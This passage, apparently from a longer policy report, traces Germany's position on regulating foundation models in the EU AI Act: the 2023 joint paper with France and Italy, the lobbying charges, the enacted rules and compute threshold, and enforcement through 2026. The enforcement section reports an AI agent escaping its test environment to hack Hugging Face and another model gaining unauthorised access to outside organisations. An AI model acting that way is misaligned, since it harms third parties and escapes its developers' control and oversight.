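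Rößner spoke ten days before the date of the joint paper, so her remarks are not a verdict on it. Christmann did give a verdict on 29 November, speaking as a Green member of the research committee. She called it "a very important success" that Germany had managed to speak with one voice with France and Italy. According to the Bundestag record, she also praised the government's position that the EU should regulate applications by risk, but not the development of models.

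Christmann and Lagodinsky, both German Greens, publicly disagreed about the same proposal. Christmann worked for the economy ministry, while Lagodinsky was negotiating for the Parliament. Rößner was closer to Lagodinsky, since she backed his group's proposals, but she had no part in the trilogue. The Greens in the government had more influence on what Germany did.

### Protest from outside parliament

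On 26 November AI4People appealed in a letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, the leaders of France, Italy and Germany. Euronews (2023) attributes the letter to Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy, and reports that it blamed the three governments for delaying the law. Two days later, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government. In a passage quoted by Bareis, they warned that if lawmakers dropped foundation models from the AI Act, a weakened or failed law "would be regarded as a historic failure".

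On 29 November, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, said the three countries must not give in to the technology industry and called innovation versus regulation a "false dichotomy", according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). She wanted them to stop delaying the negotiations so that human rights protections would become law before the 2024 European elections. The harms she described came from the use of AI in mass surveillance, policing, welfare and border control, and the German government also wanted to regulate uses of AI. Her examples are good reasons to pass the AI Act, but they do not show that developers of foundation models need duties of their own.

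Eulerpool's *Critical two weeks* reports that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, and the University of Amsterdam jointly called for mandatory assessments of the technology's effect on human rights and guaranteed access to data for researchers and civil society. Separately, AlgorithmWatch and the digital-rights network EDRi were among almost 30 organisations that criticised the draft rules on how police and other authorities could use facial recognition to identify people in recorded images.

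Before the joint paper, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and other organisations had argued in a policy brief that the EU should regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not exempt the original developers. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, 57 people and institutions joined them.

Authors had their own interest in the rules because developers train models on their books. In the Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *European cultural communities call for human-centric and culture-friendly AI regulation*, 15 organisations of writers and translators from German-speaking countries objected to the new position of Germany, France and Italy. They believed that the member states had already agreed on transparency and liability obligations for developers, and that the three countries were now abandoning these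 obligations.

On 30 November, Germany's federal and state data protection authorities issued a joint statement opposing taking foundation models out of the Act and leaving them to self-regulation, Table.Media reported. They warned that legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies. Bitkom had used the same concern to argue for the opposite position, citing the data protection law that these authorities enforce as an example of a law that leaves companies uncertain.

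### The charge of lobbying

Many critics believed that Germany, France and Italy were acting for particular companies, but the critics disagreed about which ones. Bareis wrote that the three governments had acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also cited pressure from domestic AI companies and called the new position a U-turn. AI4People, by contrast, accused the governments of representing non-European interests. Wachter thought there had probably been very strong lobbying but did not name a company.

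Bareis supports his charge mainly with figures on the technology industry in Brussels. The industry spent more than €97m a year lobbying the EU institutions, and the American companies dominated this spending. Industry lobbyists had 192 of the 271 meetings that the Commission held on two earlier digital laws. These figures make it likely that industry also tried to influence the AI Act, but they aren't evidence of how ministries in Berlin reached their position. Bareis cites no meeting between Aleph Alpha and a German minister.

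The research committee's records show how much politicians wanted Aleph Alpha to succeed. On 29 November Brandenburg, the research ministry's state secretary, praised the company's model for showing users which passages of text had led to an answer. Christmann wanted Germany to keep such companies and help them grow. Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU held up Baden-Württemberg as an example because the state was a customer of Aleph Alpha.

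Brandenburg also told the Bundestag committee that he had visited the Schwarz Gruppe the previous Friday and asked its chief executive how the ministry could help. He said the company had asked for a broad supply of talent. He also mentioned talks with other companies, which he did not want to name, mostly about computing infrastructure. The Schwarz Gruppe visit took place after the date of the joint paper, and he did not connect any of these conversations with the AI Act.

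The best-documented attempt to influence the negotiators was the letter from the German and French industry federations, which represent much larger interests than two start-ups. But Table.Media reported the letter only on 17 November, and it cannot explain how the German position began. The government had already addressed foundation models in its statement by 8 November, and according to Bareis, the talks deadlocked on 10 November. Supporters of binding rules lobbied too. KIRA, a German centre concerned with AI risks, states in the Bundestag's lobby register that it campaigned for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI.

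Hacker thought it was no accident that Germany and France, which had promising developers, wanted to keep the requirements low. He suspected that they also wanted to show investors that Europe stood for more than regulation. A government can favour a national company for such reasons without being asked. Proving secret influence would require evidence from before 8 November, such as a company's draft that reappears in the German statement, or an official's account of changing the position after a meeting with Aleph Alpha.

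## What became law and how each side's claims have fared

The European Commission ended the deadlock of November 2023 with a compromise text, which kept Spain's two tiers but weakened the regulation overall, according to Taylor Wessing. Negotiators then met on 6 December and reached a political agreement on 8 December, after what Tabea Rößner, the chair of the Bundestag's digital affairs committee, called a 38-hour marathon. The agreement included binding duties for all foundation models, which the final AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, and stricter duties for models that pose a "systemic risk".

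German industry disagreed about the result. Bernhard Rohleder, the managing director of Bitkom, dismissed it as a success for show at the expense of business and society, and said the rules on generative AI went too far (Bitkom, 2023). The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, welcomed it in *EU AI Act* (2023) as a decisive step towards legal certainty.

### Germany hesitates and agrees

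Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in Robert Habeck's economy ministry, told the digital affairs committee on 13 December that the outcome on foundation models was very close to what Germany had proposed and that the government had feared worse (Bundestag, 2023). The government did not yet have the full text. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, was more reserved. Before the final talks he had suggested that a failure of the AI Act would be less dramatic than a bad law, and he now promised to study the written result constructively but "not uncritically". The committee postponed a report on the action plan that it had been due to hear the same day.

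Wissing was still resisting the Act after its full text leaked on 22 January 2024. His hesitation worried even companies that disliked parts of the law. On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024) criticised the Act's definition of AI but warned that the Act's failure could do more damage, because the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could mean months of uncertainty. Wissing dropped his resistance four days later. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU countries give crucial nod to first-of-a-kind Artificial Intelligence law* that he was by then isolated within the coalition. France held out a little longer, but on 2 February the ambassadors of all member states approved the text.

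"I campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules," Wissing said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024). He called the outcome a workable compromise and promised to use all the room the law left to avoid double regulation. Habeck was more positive. In his ministry's announcement (BMWK, 2024), he said Europe could now use AI's potential without losing sight of the risks, and that "this balancing act has succeeded". The justice minister, Marco Buschmann, also said the law struck the right balance. The announcement quotes only these two ministers, but Bettina Stark-Watzinger had praised the law in general terms in her Brussels speech ten days earlier.

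### What the three governments lost and kept

Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU told Brantner in December that most of the joint paper had not made it into the result. She disagreed and said the paper had made a very noticeable difference. He also asked which ministry had written it. Brantner said it came from a meeting of the three economy ministers in Rome, and Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry added that the whole government had agreed on the German side of the text.

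| | Joint paper (November 2023) | AI Act (Articles 51 to 56 and 101) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | A model card; everything else through codes of conduct | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data |
| Two tiers | Rejected | Extra duties for models with systemic risk: evaluations and adversarial tests, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
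| Access to documentation | Public | Authorities on request, and customers; only the summary of training data is public |
| Codes | The main instrument | A way to show compliance with legal duties |
| Sanctions | None at first, perhaps later | Fines of up to €15m or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Supervision | A body that may check model cards | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents, examine models and order corrections |

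Germany clearly lost on the two tiers and on sanctions. Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had criticised the joint paper, concluded in the Science Media Center's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024) that the three countries' "fundamental opposition" had very probably failed. However, a form of the observation period survived. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. This gave developers a year without fines, as the three governments had wanted, but with a fixed end date.

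The Act kept the codes but gave them a different function. In the joint paper, they would have replaced most legal duties. Under the Act, a developer can follow a code of practice to show that it meets its duties, until official technical standards exist. If the developer of a model with systemic risk follows neither a code nor a standard, it has to prove to the Commission that its own methods are adequate, according to the copy of the law in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Brantner told the committee that this was "exactly the proposal" Germany had made, but it differs because a developer that ignores the code still has to obey the law. Meyer-Cabri made the more modest and more defensible claim that the initiative had left one area less regulated than the Parliament originally intended.

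The joint paper called for more openness than the AI Act requires, because it would have made every developer publish its model card. The Act also exempts open-source models from much of the documentation, unless they pose a systemic risk. Brantner said the German government was critical of that exemption.

In the earlier example of a developer whose model card hides a bias against women, the AI Office can now demand the developer's internal tests, get access to the model and impose a fine. Rejected applicants can also complain, at least in principle. But if the model is below the upper tier, the law still mainly requires the developer to describe it honestly, with no general duty to remove the bias. On this point, the enacted rules are closer to the joint paper than either side tended to admit.

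### The compute threshold

The Act presumes a systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model. This is a tenth of the number Spain first had in mind and ten times the one Hacker preferred. Developers can estimate the figure beforehand with a rule of thumb:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

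Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well above it. The smaller model would also exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens. The threshold is therefore based on the amount of computation used in training, which is only loosely related to a model's size.

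The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros, which spares most start-ups the stricter duties. In December 2023, the German government knew of two models above the threshold, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

Mario Brandenburg, Stark-Watzinger's state secretary, had objected that any such number would soon look as quaint as a megabyte. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, however, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law to take account of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It can also place a smaller model in the upper tier if the model is equally capable or has an equal impact, and may consider the number of users in deciding this. Brantner said Germany had wanted this flexibility.

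The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, two and a half years after the negotiators chose it, although smaller training runs now produce much better models than they did then. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported results comparable to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations by the rule of thumb, a third of the threshold. Brandenburg was right that a fixed number becomes outdated quickly, though he had offered no better measure.

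### The code of practice and the first enforcement

In July 2025 independent experts completed the code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups that critics had accused the three governments of protecting. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In 2026 the European Commission said that most of the relevant providers had signed and were implementing the code.

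The three governments had expected developers to accept codes, and the companies' signatures are some evidence that they were right. But the companies signed when the law already bound them, a year before fines became possible, and any company that didn't sign had to find another way to comply. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many companies would have followed a code without penalties.

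Enforcement offers a better test of each side's claims. The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. He had found the supervisors very cooperative until then, but now they expected finished documentation and put additional questions to developers of models with systemic risk. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The joint paper had proposed something like the channel for these companies.

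Two incidents during the summer had made the matter urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies then voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is probably the clearest evidence so far for the critics' view of voluntary commitments, because the companies chose what to hand over and the regulator needed a legal power to ask for the rest.

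Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Binding duties had been in force for almost a year by then, so the law alone did not keep the authorities informed.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is uncertain whether the AI Office has enough people to do this. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose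 models alone.

### Risk before any customer is involved

The incidents are also relevant to the joint paper's main claim, that the risks lie in the application of AI systems and not in the technology. The harm happened while the two companies were testing their own models, not because a customer had misused the agent. A law that covered only finished applications, such as hiring tools, would not have covered it.

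A defender of the German position could reply, with some justification, that running an agent is also a use, and that these developers contained their agents badly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Such questions concern how a developer handles a model, which the 2023 debate about models and applications largely overlooked. But the AI Office can ask them only because developers have duties under the law.

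It is disputed whether the Act covers testing before a model's release. Lawyers argue that its research exemption puts such testing beyond the AI Office's reach, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as raising this question. The exemption covers testing and development before a model comes onto the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. The Commission, however, points out that developers must notify it as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least some duties begin before release.

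Germany had fought for this research exemption. Stark-Watzinger's ministry had demanded it in the action plan, and in December 2023 Brantner called it "extremely important", saying that rules for research would have prevented many new developments. At the same meeting, Barbara Benkstein of the AfD again raised the Left's question of how to separate research from commercial use. Brantner answered that the law draws this line in other fields and that courts have experience with it. No court has yet had to decide where the line falls when an AI agent leaves the laboratory by itself.

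Other harms fit the German view better. After AI-generated nude images of real people became a problem, the EU banned systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and is based on what a system does, whatever model it is built on.

### Aleph Alpha and Mistral

Supporters of the joint paper feared that binding rules would hold back European developers. At first sight, what happened to Aleph Alpha seems to confirm this. The company stopped competing to build the most advanced models and turned to software that helps organisations integrate AI. In April 2026 it agreed to join the Canadian company Cohere, and the two settled the terms on 16 September. They describe the deal as a merger, but *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) cites a person familiar with it who said that Cohere, the larger company, was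 buying Aleph Alpha. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. In September regulators had yet to approve the deal.

The AI Act probably did not cause this. Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was less than €1m, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), and no duty for its models applied until two years later. In the month of the dispute, it had investors willing to pay hundreds of millions but few paying customers. Cohere, by comparison, reached annual recurring revenue of $240m in 2026. Aleph Alpha has also not stopped making models. In October it released a language model called Kolibri for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

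Mistral developed its models under the same law and did much better. In September 2026 it raised €3bn at a valuation of €21bn. Soltys counts Mistral and Cohere as the only leading AI laboratories outside the United States and China, and says they appeal to customers who do not want a provider subject to American or Chinese law.

Two companies' histories can't show that the rules did no harm, because the rules may have kept other start-ups from being founded, and Mistral might have grown faster without the paperwork. Still, Table.Media's *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023), an opinion piece published days after the agreement, predicted that two tiers would benefit European start-ups and not harm Aleph Alpha, and nothing in either company's history contradicts it. Money and computing power appear to have mattered more than the rules. The Schwarz Gruppe, which owns the supermarket chain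 Lidl, promised the combined company €500m and is building a German data centre for 100,000 AI chips, the scale LAION had called for in 2023.

### German policy since 2024

The coalition collapsed in November 2024. Stark-Watzinger left the government with the other FDP ministers, while Wissing left the party instead and remained digital minister. The collapse delayed the law that Germany needed to apply the AI Act at home. Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for member states to name the responsible authorities, as the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* explains. Other countries were also late, and by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their central contact point.

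The CDU/CSU, which had criticised the division of digital policy among several ministries, led the next government and set up a separate digital ministry. In September 2025 this ministry presented a draft law that would make the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, the central authority. The delay mainly affected the supervision of high-risk uses, the part of the Act that Germany had always preferred. It hardly affected foundation models, because the Commission supervises them.

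On 18 November 2025 Germany's new government also joined France in calling for a postponement of the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed one the next day in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The version that became law moves the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amendments leave the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models in place.

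As of December 2026, the duties for model developers are in force but the rules for high-risk uses are not, which is close to the reverse of what Germany wanted in 2023. A company that sells a tool for sorting job applications does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, while the developer of the model inside it must already document its work and answer the AI Office's questions.
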